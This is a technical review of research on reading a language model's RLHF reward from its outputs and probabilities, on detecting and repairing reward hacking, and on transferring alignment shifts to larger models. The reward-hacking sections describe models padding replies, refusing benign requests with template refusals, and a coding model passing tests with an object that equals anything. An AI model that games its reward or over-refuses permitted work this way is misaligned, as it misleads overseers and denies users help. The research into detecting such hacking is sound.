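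The plateau suggests that sampling error doesn't explain the remaining disagreement. The network may have estimated the log-ratio reward about as well as it can, and the log-ratio may differ from the training reward because PPO stopped short of the optimum. Prompt constants may also have lowered the correlation, if the researchers pooled replies to different prompts. They had both models, so they could have computed the log-ratios directly and compared them with the training reward.

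Another useful check would be to compare each recovered reward with all five training rewards. Reward models trained to favour good replies presumably agree to some extent, so part of the 0.89 may reflect general quality. If the reward recovered from the model trained with Ultra-RM matched Ultra-RM much better than it matched HelpSteer2, that would show the method had picked up what was specific to that model's training.

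### Same score, different replies

In the retraining test, the researchers trained the base model with PPO on the recovered reward. They compared the result with two other methods that use the same models' replies. Imitation fine-tunes the base model on the aligned model's replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies, here with the aligned model's as the preferred one and the base model's as the rejected one. GPT-4 compared each trained model with the aligned model, and a model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won.

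| Model | Training reward achieved | KL divergence from aligned model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.15 | 0.0458 | 18.2% |
| Imitation | 3.78 | 0.0442 | 38.5% |
| PPO on recovered reward | 4.41 | 0.024 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 4.52 | 0.018 | 49.6% |
| Aligned model | 4.55 | 0 | 50.0% |

PPO on the recovered reward achieved 94% of the aligned model's gain in training reward, slightly below the 96–99% that the researchers claim across the five rewards. The retrained model's replies are about as good as the aligned model's, as judged by the training reward and GPT-4. But the KL divergence fell by only 48%, so the retrained model's distribution over replies is still about halfway between those of the two models.

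Policies that behave differently can earn the same average reward. In the three-note example, the aligned model writes the threat, the complaint and the proposal to talk with probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, for an average reward of 1.35. A model that writes them with probabilities 0.325, 0 and 0.675 has the same average, but its KL divergence from the aligned model is 0.36, more than the base model's 0.33. Judged by average reward alone, this model would be a perfect recovery, although it threatens the neighbour nearly twice as often as the aligned model.

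The KL figures also seem too small to be divergences between the models' whole replies. If 0.0458 were such a divergence, the probability of any event could differ by at most about 15 percentage points between the two models. An even-handed judge would then prefer the base model's reply in at least 35% of comparisons, but GPT-4 did so in only 18.2%. The figures may be averages per token, in which case a divergence of 0.024 adds up to 4.8 over a 200-token reply. A typical reply from the retrained model would then be about 120 times as likely under that model as under the aligned one. Or the figures may have a misplaced decimal point, since the paper gives the divergence for the default settings as 0.021 in some places and 0.21 in others. If the same error affects every row of the table, the 48% figure is still correct.

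DPO probably came closer because it changes the model's probabilities directly. It raises the preferred reply's log-ratio relative to the rejected reply's, which makes the log-ratio an implicit reward. With pairs like these and a DPO strength of $\beta=1$, the loss is lowest when the trained model is identical to the aligned model. IR³ adds two sources of error, because the small reward network has to represent the difference between the models and PPO then has to find the optimal policy for that network.

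The KL penalty may have added a third problem. Retraining with the recovered reward requires a penalty of strength 1, but the researchers kept the PPO settings of the original run. They acknowledge that DPO performs better, but argue that a separate reward network is worth having because one can examine its parts.

Imitating the aligned model by fine-tuning on its replies raised the training reward by 1.63 but reduced the divergence from that model by only 3%. This may be partly because fine-tuning mainly penalises a model for failing to write what the aligned model writes, while the KL divergence in the table penalises it for writing what the aligned model would not. Still, one would expect a larger reduction, so the KL figures may be less reliable than the scores.

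### Splitting the reward into features

The last layer of the reward network computes the score as a weighted sum of its internal activations, $\hat R=w^\top h+b$. A single entry of $h$ usually has no clear meaning. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h\approx\sum_j f_j d_j+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

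Here $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, $f_j$ is how active it is for the given reply, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed offset. Only a small number of the $f_j$ can be above zero for any one reply. Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

$$\hat R(p,o)\approx\sum_j\omega_j f_j(p,o)+C,\qquad \omega_j=w^\top d_j,$$

so that each feature adds its own amount to the reward. Ordinary training of the autoencoder would only try to reproduce $h$. The researchers also penalise any change in the score, since a small error in $h$ could otherwise have a large effect on the reward.

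For example, with $C=0$, a padded note to the neighbour might get 1.8 points for proposing a talk and 1.2 for restating the problem several times, a total of 3.0. A brief note might get 1.7 points for the proposal and 0.1 for restating the problem, a total of 1.8. Repetition accounts for 1.1 points of the padded note's 1.2-point lead.

To decide which features amount to hacking, the researchers need a set of replies already known to be hacked. They flag a feature if it adds to the reward of these replies on average and its contribution is at least two standard deviations above what is typical. To check the threshold, they draw 1,000 random sets of ordinary replies and count how often a feature scores as high on those, correcting for testing many features at once.

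This check guards against chance differences between hacked and ordinary replies, but not against systematic differences unrelated to hacking. If most overcautious replies in the labelled set were about medicines, a feature for medical topics could pass the check. Comparing hacked and ordinary replies to the same prompts would largely prevent this.

The researchers applied the method to two realistic kinds of reward hacking. For a model biased towards long replies, they found 22 features in four groups: verbose elaboration (8 features), restatement (6), unnecessary caveats (5) and list-like padding (3). For a model that refused too much, they found 19 features in three groups: refusal templates (7), hedging and deference (7) and appeals to safety (5). GPT-4o labelled each feature after reading the 100 passages from the hacked replies that activated it most.

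The researchers say IR³ found these patterns without anyone specifying what to look for, but GPT-4o read only passages from replies already chosen as too long or too cautious. Labels such as "verbosity" and "refusal" are therefore unsurprising, though the subtypes are new information. For instance, a developer could learn that the reward favours unnecessary caveats as well as repetition.

How the autoencoder divides the reward into features also depends on how the replies vary. If useful detail and padding always occur together, the autoencoder may put them in one feature, and removing that feature would remove both. A different autoencoder might divide the same reward differently.

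### Detecting hacked replies

In the detection test, the researchers add up the contributions of the flagged features and use the size of the total to separate hacked replies from others. For each kind of hacking, the table compares this method's AUROC with that of the training reward's score and that of a simple rule designed for that kind, such as reply length. In the synthetic case, the researchers used a proxy reward for RLHF and kept a separate gold reward to measure true quality.

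| Kind of hacking | Training reward | Rule of thumb | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Long replies | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The flagged features detect hacks clearly better than both alternatives in all three cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because neither alternative learns from labelled hacks. A fairer comparison would be with a linear classifier trained on the same labelled replies and internal activations. If it also reached about 0.9, the recovered reward would add little to detection, though it might still help explain why RLHF produced the hack. The paper's abstract also mentions a precision above 90% for identifying hacking features. This is a separate claim about individual features, and it is hard to verify for a real length bias because nobody has a complete list of the correct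 features.

The score's treatment of the constant $C$ is also a problem. The researchers include $C$ in the hacking part of the reward and then take the absolute value of the total. Suppose the flagged features contribute −1, 0 and 1 to the rewards of three replies. With $C=0$, the absolute values are 1, 0 and 1, so the first reply looks as hacked as the third. With $C=5$, they are 4, 5 and 6, so the first reply looks the least hacked. Training doesn't determine the overall level of the reward, so the ranking of the replies could depend on an arbitrary number. Leaving out $C$ and keeping the sign would avoid this.

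### Repairing the aligned model

The researchers tried four ways of retraining the aligned model:

- Method A trains on the reward without the flagged features.
- Method B also subtracts the flagged features' contribution, so that using them costs points.
- Method C trains on the clean reward but limits the average hacking contribution to a fixed ceiling, typically 10–20% of its original value. It raises the penalty when the model is above the ceiling and lowers it when the model is below.
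- Method D samples 16 replies per prompt, picks the one that scores best under method B's reward, discards it if its hacking contribution is still too high, and fine-tunes the model on what is left.

Under method A, the padded note to the neighbour would still score slightly higher than the brief one, at 1.8 points to 1.7. Under method B, with a subtraction weight of 1, the brief note would lead by 1.6 points to 0.6. Method B discourages padding more strongly, but it would also discourage notes that are long for good reason.

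The next table compares the four methods with the hacked model and with InfoRM, a reward-model training method that aims to filter out irrelevant information. InfoRM is the best of the general safeguards on most of these measures. The gap is the proxy reward minus the gold reward in the synthetic case, and the refusal rates come from the overly cautious model.

| Model | Gold reward | Proxy–gold gap | Refusals, benign prompts | Refusals, harmful prompts |
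|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Method A | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Method B | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Method C | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Method D | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Method B reduced the gap between proxy and gold reward by 78%. The gold reward rose by 0.86 and the proxy reward fell by 0.59, from 5.38 to 4.79, so more than half of the improvement came from better replies rather than from lower proxy reward. The drop in benign refusals is also encouraging, because the model still refused about nine in ten harmful requests.

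The researchers rank method D last, which fits this table. But on the length-biased model, it won 71.8% of comparisons at matched length, more than any other method. It also uses much less compute, at 5–10 GPU-hours compared with 20–50 for the others, so it may be the most practical choice.

As in the detection test, the general safeguards had no labelled hacks. A developer with several hundred examples of padding could train a classifier on them and subtract its score from the original training reward. Comparing that with method B would show whether recovering the reward improves the repair. Anyone who can retrain an aligned model is likely to be its developer, who already has the training reward, or a user of open weights, who usually doesn't. IR³ seems more useful for users of open weights, if the base model is also available.

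The follow-up study gives reason to doubt that such repairs last. Beigi and colleagues trained a coding model on a reward with three loopholes. One let a program pass a test by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. When about 40% of the model's solutions exploited a loophole, they switched the reward to a complete set of tests, and the share fell to 3%. But when asked about hacked solutions, the model still recognised about as often as before that a solution was wrong, that the old tests would accept it, and why. After 80 steps they restored the old reward, and the share returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original training.

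That experiment did not use IR³'s repair methods, and a model may not need special knowledge to write overlong replies. Still, the IR³ results show only how the models behaved just after the repair. To test whether method B removed the tendency to pad replies or only suppressed it, researchers could continue training a repaired model on the original reward and count the steps until the padding returns.

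### Known and unknown faults

The researchers acknowledge that IR³ needs about 100–500 labelled examples of a hack, and that collecting them requires some idea of what the hack looks like. The first stage needs no labels, so an unknown hack might well raise the recovered reward. But the method flags a feature only if it is unusually active in the labelled replies. Suppose RLHF has taught a model both to pad its replies and to flatter the user. If an auditor supplies only examples of padding, the flattery features will most likely stay in the "clean" part of the reward, unless the padded replies also contain more flattery than usual.

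Retraining could then make the flattery worse, because Method B lowers the reward for padding but not for flattery, and more flattery may recover some of the lost reward. Beigi and colleagues saw a similar shift in their coding experiment. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model moved to the remaining one, which accounted for 85–91% of its hacks. The KL penalty in IR³'s repair limits how much the model can change, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones.

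The two realistic faults in the IR³ tests, long replies and refusal templates, are also easy to recognise in text, so labelling a few hundred examples is quick. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study, describes an AI agent that looks for hacking by comparing checkpoints from a training run. The agent's three successful cases mainly involved particular words, structures or templates, and subtler hacks may need closer comparison of meaning or help from people. Rogero finds that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, so examples may be hardest to collect for the models that most need an audit.

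The published experiments on IR³ do not test whether the recovered reward can reveal a fault that nobody has labelled. To test this directly, researchers could plant two hacks in the training reward and give the auditor examples of only one. The auditor could then look through the features that contribute most to the recovered reward, whether or not the method had flagged them, and try to name the other hack.

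## Reading the reward from output probabilities and moving it to another model

IR³ trains a network to estimate the log-ratio reward from samples, but an investigator who can read both models' output probabilities can calculate it directly. Each model assigns a probability to every token of a reply, given the text before it. The reply's log-ratio is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities under the aligned model minus the sum under the base model, and computing it takes one pass through each model. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests how reward models handle diverse preferences, includes rewards of this kind and notes that they require both the trained model and its reference model.

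### For which models the reading is exact

The idea comes from DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. They put the inverted formula for the optimal policy into the Bradley–Terry model, where the prompt constant cancels. The loss for one pair is

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(o^+|p)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(o^+|p)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(o^-|p)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(o^-|p)}\right),$$

where $o^+$ is the reply that the annotators preferred. This is the usual loss for training a reward model, except that the scores come from the language model's own probabilities.

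For a model trained with DPO, $\beta$ times the log-ratio is therefore exactly the reward that training fitted to the annotators' choices. This is true even if training stopped early, provided the investigator uses the developer's reference model. That reward may not match the annotators' preferences about replies they never compared.

For a model trained with PPO, the reward read from the output probabilities is exact only at the optimum, and then only up to the prompt constant. Several rounds of training complicate both cases. If a developer runs DPO three times on different data, using the result of each round as the reference for the next, the log-ratio between the final model and the original reference is the sum of the three rounds' log-ratios. The investigator therefore recovers the sum of three rewards, each divided by its own $\beta$.

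Other models have a log-ratio but were not trained on a reward. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the log-ratio for Llama-2-chat, which was trained with RLHF, and for Vicuna, which was only fine-tuned on people's conversations with ChatGPT. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) applies the reading to two models from different companies, to find the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B. That reward is well defined, although nobody trained Llama that way. A log-ratio describes how two models differ, and it is evidence about a training reward only if we know how one model came from the other.

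The same paper reports a problem with rare tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million, the log-ratio is 6.9, although both models would almost never write the token. A search for the tokens with the highest reward could easily return mostly tokens like this. The paper uses a mixture weighting to reduce their influence, but the weighted score is no longer the reward in the formula for the optimum.

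### Moving the shift to a larger model

If the log-ratio captures a reward, it should also be usable with a different base model. Mitchell and colleagues do this without any training, in a method they call emulated fine-tuning. They multiply a large base model's probabilities by the ratio from a small pair of models:

$$\pi(o|p)\propto\pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{base}}(o|p)\,\frac{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{aligned}}(o|p)}{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{base}}(o|p)}.$$

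This is the optimum for the large model if the reward is the small pair's log-ratio and the KL penalty has strength 1. Suppose the small pair is the note-writer with $\beta=1$, and a larger base model writes the threat, the complaint and the proposal with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The formula gives 0.042, 0.173 and 0.784, the same probabilities that RLHF with the original reward would have produced from the larger model. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to one also removes the prompt constant.

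Rescaling over all possible replies is infeasible for real text, so Mitchell and colleagues apply the correction one token at a time. In the example, this gives the proposal a probability of 0.818, which is slightly too high. The small model's ratio for the opening word "Your" reflects how often its notes that began with "Your" turned into threats. The larger model writes threats less often after "Your", so the correction lowers the probability of that word too much.

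Tests of the method covered the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families, using 256 prompts from Anthropic's conversations and 256 from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 judged the replies. Adding a small model's shift to a large base model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small fine-tuned model and the large one. The gain in helpfulness was smaller. If both sizes had been optimal for the same reward, the emulated model would have matched the large fine-tuned model on everything, apart from the token-level error. The shortfall suggests that the large model learned things from fine-tuning that the small model's shift doesn't contain.

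Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, apply essentially the same token-level correction. They took the shift from Llama-2-7B to its chat version and added it to the 13B and 70B base models. These are their results for 70B on open-ended instructions (AlpacaFarm), arithmetic word problems (GSM), toxic continuations (ToxiGen) and misleading questions (TruthfulQA), all in per cent:

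| Model | AlpacaFarm win rate | GSM accuracy | ToxiGen toxicity | TruthfulQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 |
| 70B base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 |
| 70B base with the 7B shift | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| 70B chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 |

When open-ended answers to TruthfulQA were included as a fifth measure, the shift closed an average of 88% of the gap between the base and chat models at 70B and 91% at 13B.

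These averages make the transfer look more complete than it is. The corrected model can also be read as the 7B chat model plus the difference between the two base models. If the base models were identical, the result would be the 7B chat model, which on its own would close about 87% of the gap at 13B and 76% at 70B. Most of the gap comes from things that any chat model does and a base model doesn't, such as answering the question. On arithmetic, where model size matters more, the shift closed only 53% of the gap at 70B.

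The method did worse with training that had added specialised knowledge. Liu and colleagues took the shift from Llama-2-7B to a version trained further on code and added it to the 70B base model. The share of programming problems solved within ten attempts rose from 62.0% to 70.7%. The 7B code model alone solved 68.9%, and a 70B model that had itself been trained further on code solved 89.2%.

Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, use the small model's shift to train the larger model. Leaving aside scaling factors, the loss for one reply is

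$$\left[\ln\frac{\pi^{\text{large}}(o|p)}{\pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{base}}(o|p)}-\ln\frac{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{aligned}}(o|p)}{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{base}}(o|p)}\right]^2.$$

Training matches the larger model's log-ratio to that of the small pair. A coefficient scales one log-ratio relative to the other, so the larger model's shift can be stronger than the small model's. The method uses no reward network or reinforcement learning, and it produces a single model that generates text without the small pair.

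A loss of this kind has no term for the prompt constant. In the three-note example, the larger model's log-ratios at the optimum are all 0.52 lower than the small pair's. If the larger model matched them exactly, its three probabilities would add up to 1.69 instead of 1. This problem is probably milder with real text, because the training data contain only a few of the possible replies, and the probabilities of the others can change to keep the total at 1.

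Training Qwen2-7B-Instruct in this way raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 39.7% to 49.6%. The trained model also reached a length-controlled win rate of 47.0% on AlpacaEval 2, which also compares replies to instructions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that alignment behaviour can transfer from a weaker model to a stronger one and even become more pronounced.

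That amplification needn't come from the larger model's greater ability. *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* describes ExPO, a method that takes a model before and after alignment training and extrapolates beyond the aligned version. It reports better alignment without using a larger model. For many models, alignment training may have stopped before benchmark scores peaked, in which case a larger change in the same direction would help a model of any size. Because the scale of a log-ratio depends on $\beta$, an improvement from enlarging the log-ratio is weak evidence of how accurately it represents the original reward.

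A transferred reward can also improve benchmark results without being right in detail, since a rough preference for clear, complete answers might be enough. A stricter test would be to train the small model on a known reward, apply the resulting shift in output probabilities to a larger model, and compare its replies one by one with those of a large model trained directly on that reward.

### Other prompts and other wordings

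An auditor would want to know how the log-ratio scores text that neither training nor sampling covered. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's log-ratio reward with a separately trained reward model. In each comparison, both started from the same language model and learned from the same labelled pairs. The study used three language models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and three preference datasets. It tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five others. A reward was right about a pair if it favoured the reply that the annotator (a person or GPT-4) had preferred.

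On held-out pairs from the same set, the two kinds of reward did about equally well, with the separate reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other sets, it was ahead in over 90% of experiments, by about 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. For example, with Gemma-2B trained on Anthropic's preferences, both rewards scored 70.8% on held-out pairs from the same set, but on the other sets the separate reward model scored 64.1% and the reward read from output probabilities scored 59.7%.

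Lin and colleagues also varied the prompts and replies separately. In one test they kept the original prompts and took the replies from two Llama-3-8B models. In another they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The log-ratio did worse than the separate reward model in both. They also used each reward to label new replies for two more rounds of DPO. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with the log-ratio.

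*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. Suppose DPO raises the probability of a note that begins "Could we talk?". "Could" becomes more likely as the first word, so other first words must become less likely. The log-ratio of "Shall we have a chat?" can therefore fall, even though the two notes mean the same thing. A separate reward model scores a hidden representation of the whole text, which is similar for both notes, so raising one score tends to raise the other.

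They prove an extreme version for one-word replies when training leaves the hidden representations fixed. The DPO loss then depends only on the difference between the two words' raw scores, before the model turns these into probabilities. Training changes the scores only of words that occur in the training pairs. The probabilities of unseen words still change, because probabilities must add up to one, but they all change by the same factor for a given prompt. Any two unseen words therefore keep equal log-ratios, so the reward can't rank them and its accuracy is exactly 50%. A separate reward model can rank them correctly if the hidden representations are well organised.

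The log-ratio did even worse in an experiment with longer replies and no frozen representations. Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and wrote four replies that agreed, which counted as preferred, and four that disagreed. The separate reward model and the log-ratio both ranked these replies perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the separate reward model was still perfect, but the log-ratio was right about 2% of the time. It had learned to favour particular wordings of agreement and, as a side effect, ranked other ways of agreeing below other ways of disagreeing.

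Their larger experiments covered six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Separate reward model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
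| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The fifth row is the most worrying for an auditor. The log-ratio looked nearly perfect on held-out data from the same source but was close to chance on other maths problems, so an auditor who tests only familiar prompts may miss the failure.

Some researchers had suspected that the log-ratio does worse because the model must learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Pythia-1B's log-ratio distinguished valid from invalid routes with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, although the model never wrote a valid route. Training can raise the probability of a correct answer without making it likely enough to appear in samples, so an investigator who couldn't see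 output probabilities would have missed this preference.

Both studies examine models trained with DPO on labelled pairs, and both evaluate the reward against the annotators' preferences. If a DPO model disfavours a paraphrase of a preferred reply, the log-ratio accurately reflects what training did to the model but is a misleading guide to what the annotators wanted. PPO uses a separate training reward, which the log-ratio can misrepresent. But PPO also scores the model's own replies during training, including any paraphrases it writes, so the mismatch on paraphrases could be smaller. Measuring it would require training a model with PPO on a known reward and checking whether log-ratios and rewards agree on paraphrases of its replies.

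These results also give a reason to fit a reward network even when the output probabilities are available. The reward networks of Bou and colleagues and of IR³ estimate the same log-ratio, but from hidden representations of the text, so they may give paraphrases more similar scores. They would then estimate the log-ratio less exactly but might be closer to the training reward, although DPO did better than the fitted network in the IR³ retraining test.

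### Another task

The evidence conflicts on whether the log-ratio or a separate reward model does better when moved from chat to maths and code, a bigger change than moving to new prompts of the same kind. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, the log-ratio learned from chat scored ten points higher on maths and code than the separate reward model. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on the same chat preferences, UltraFeedback, and tested it on the reasoning part of a benchmark that Razin and colleagues also used. The log-ratio scored 71.7% and the separate reward model 83.0%. When they trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models, the log-ratio scored higher, with 73.6% against 62.0%.

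The two groups used different language models and training settings, and neither explains when the log-ratio should perform better. Both kinds of reward were close to chance in the other direction, from maths to chat and code. A log-ratio reward may work on a new task, but an auditor can't predict when from the published results.

Moving a shift to a larger model provides only indirect evidence. Adding the 7B chat shift to the 70B base model more than tripled its accuracy on arithmetic word problems. But the base model often failed to address the question, so the gain may come largely from writing out an answer step by step rather than from a reward for correct arithmetic.

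### Format, length and style

The comparisons of Mitchell and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues use base models that had only learned to continue text. Llama-2-chat also had fine-tuning on demonstrations before its RLHF, so the log-ratio against Llama-2 has two parts:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}}{\pi_{\text{pretrained}}}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}}{\pi_{\text{demo}}}+\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{demo}}}{\pi_{\text{pretrained}}}.$$

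Only the first part reflects RLHF. The second reflects what the model learned from the demonstrations, such as answering in the expected format, stopping at the end of the answer and sounding like an assistant.

The second part can easily be larger. Suppose RLHF gave the same reward to two notes that propose a talk, a formal one with "Dear neighbour" and "Kind regards" and one without. If the demonstrations had made the formal note 100 times as likely and the other only twice as likely, the full log-ratio would favour the formal note by $\ln 50$, or 3.9 points. The training rewards for the three notes in the earlier example spanned only 2 points. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the developer had rewarded formality above everything else.

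Liu and colleagues compared the 13B base model's predictions before and after adding the chat shift to see which tokens it changed most. The largest increases were in stylistic tokens and tokens used in reasoning. They take this as further evidence that alignment mainly affects style rather than knowledge. In another experiment, they took the shift from a 7B model fine-tuned on worked arithmetic solutions, which put the final answer after four hash marks, and added it to larger models. At least 99.7% of the larger models' solutions then used the same marks, although these models had not been trained on that format. Format evidently transfers very reliably, which may help explain why transfer looks so successful on benchmarks where base models fail because they don't answer properly.

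*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) proposes using the log-ratio between public instruction-tuned and base models to detect machine-written text. To the extent that this works, the log-ratio must differ between human and machine writing even when the quality is the same. A careful human answer could then get a lower reward than a mediocre chatbot answer just because it doesn't read like a chatbot wrote it.

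Length adds to the problem. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) notes that a separate reward model produces its score at the last token, while the log-ratio sums contributions from every token. If an assistant-like style adds an average of 0.05 per token, a 200-token reply gets 10 points from style and a 100-token reply gets 5. Dividing by the number of tokens would remove this advantage, but it would also hide most of any length bonus the developer had actually used.

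Zhu and colleagues also tried their method with the shift from a pretrained model to its instruction-tuned version, but the win rate stayed below 10%. Perhaps so much of this shift concerns format that it is a poor training signal for quality. But Liu and colleagues got good chat performance by applying a similar shift during generation, so the training method may also have contributed to the low win rate.

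The best remedy is to use the checkpoint from just before RLHF as the base model, which removes the second part of the log-ratio. Developers often don't release that checkpoint. An auditor who has only the pretrained model could instead compare replies that differ in the property of interest but match in format, length and tone, such as two equally polite notes of the same length, only one of which contains a veiled threat. This reduces the influence of style. However, the demonstrations may also have discouraged threats, and with only the pretrained model, the auditor cannot separate their effect from that of RLHF.

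## Stating the recovered objective in words and in internal features

A recovered reward gives each reply a number. If a padded note to the neighbour scores 3.0 and a brief one 1.8, an auditor can't tell from the scores why the padded one did better. The reason could be the length, the second apology or the "Kind regards". The auditor can edit the note and score it again, but this only tests explanations somebody has already thought of. A reward network like the one in IR³ may therefore rank replies accurately without showing which features of a reply raise its score.

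*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces Obj-Disco, a method that rewrites a reward as a short list of weighted phrases. Obj-Disco needs the training reward's scores as well as checkpoints from the training run. It therefore translates a known reward into words, which is an easier problem than inferring an unknown reward, as the studies in the earlier sections do.

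### From scores to phrases

Obj-Disco borrows from matching pursuit, a technique that approximates a signal by adding one component at a time, always the one that best explains what is left over. Here the components are phrases such as "increase response length". Each round has four steps:

1. The program draws 100 prompts at random and collects every checkpoint's replies to them. It compares the training reward of these replies with the weighted sum of the phrases found so far, and keeps the 25 prompts where the two differ most on average.
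2. GPT-4o-mini reads the successive replies to three of these prompts at a time and proposes two phrases for what changes over training. It also sees the phrases already on the list, so that it looks for something new.
3. GPT-4o-mini scores replies on each proposed phrase. A linear regression, which allows no negative weights, fits these scores to the training reward on all checkpoints but the last. The program selects the phrase that gives the smallest error on the last checkpoint.
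4. The selected phrase joins the list if it passes two checks, one for whether people could understand it and one for whether its average score follows a smooth trend over training.

The rounds continue until the list has as many phrases as the user asked for. Suppose the first phrase for the note-writer is "propose a talk". The largest remaining errors might be on prompts where the notes became padded, because those notes would have a higher reward than the phrase predicts. The next proposed phrases would probably mention length.

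The two checks are lenient. The first compares GPT-4o-mini's score with the average of its own score and GPT-4.1-nano's, and allows a mean difference of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models can therefore differ by 0.3 on average, as when one gives 0.8 and the other 0.5. The second check allows a mean squared error of 0.12, so a phrase's average score could miss the fitted curve by a third of the scale at every checkpoint and still count as predictable.

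### How well the phrases replace the reward

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, trained with PPO or GRPO on summaries, dialogue, general instructions and a mixture that included maths and code. In the controlled tests, the training reward was the average of a language model's scores for three phrases, which for dialogue were thoroughness, ethics and clarity. The other tests used a learned reward model, such as one built on DeBERTa or one from the Skywork family.

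Chen and colleagues retrained the base model on the weighted phrases. They then divided the retrained model's average training reward by that of the original aligned model. This ratio, which they call Model-Fit, consistently exceeded 90% in the main tests. Asking GPT-4o-mini for a complete list all at once sometimes scored nearly as high, but the results varied more between runs.

The abstract describes this result as capturing more than 90% of "reward behavior", which is easy to misread because the ratio does not subtract the base model's score and depends on the reward's arbitrary level. In the three-note example, the base model averages 0.70 and the aligned model 1.35, so the base model would have a Model-Fit of 52% with no further training. Adding 10 to every reward, which does not affect training, would raise this to 94%. The share of the improvement over the base model, as in the IR³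 retraining test, would be more informative.

Another weakness of the controlled dialogue test is that the prompt asking GPT-4o-mini for phrases includes three examples that nearly match the three objectives it was supposed to discover: minimising harmful content, increasing specific detail, and improving clarity and coherence. When the researchers asked for five objectives instead of three, the first three again matched the true ones, but the last two, empathy and personalised follow-up questions, were not part of the reward. An auditor who didn't know the true number of objectives would have had no obvious reason to reject the last two.

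Chen and colleagues also ran three studies with people recruited online:

- Sixteen participants saw a reply from the aligned model and chose the most similar of four others, in 480 comparisons. They chose the model trained on Obj-Disco's phrases 35.6% of the time, the model trained on the one-go list 27.1%, the base model 20.6%, and a model trained on phrases from an iterative filtering method 16.7%.
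- Twenty participants looked at replies that Obj-Disco had selected to illustrate an objective, and tried to pick its description from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time, compared with 25.5% for randomly selected replies.
- Fifteen participants scored replies on the phrases themselves. Their scores had a correlation of 0.497 with the language model's.

The first study is the best evidence that the phrases capture something about the training, because it compares replies instead of average scores. Including a second reply from the aligned model as a fifth option would have shown how high the percentage could go. The other two results are discouraging for a method meant to make rewards readable. People picked the wrong description about 60% of the time, even though the examples were chosen to help them and the wrong options were supposed to be unrelated to the right one.

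### An unintended objective

For a case study on safety, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a public helpfulness reward model built on GPT-2. The prompts came from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's conversations, where users often ask for things that a model should refuse. One run of Obj-Disco returned these objectives:

| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Enhance specificity and clarity in practical advice | 0.35 |
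| Increase response length and verbosity | 0.27 |
| Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts | 0.08 |

The last one is plausible because a reward that gives high scores to helpful answers and ignores harm will also give a high score to a helpful answer to a harmful request. The researchers read the final model's replies to confirm the behaviour.

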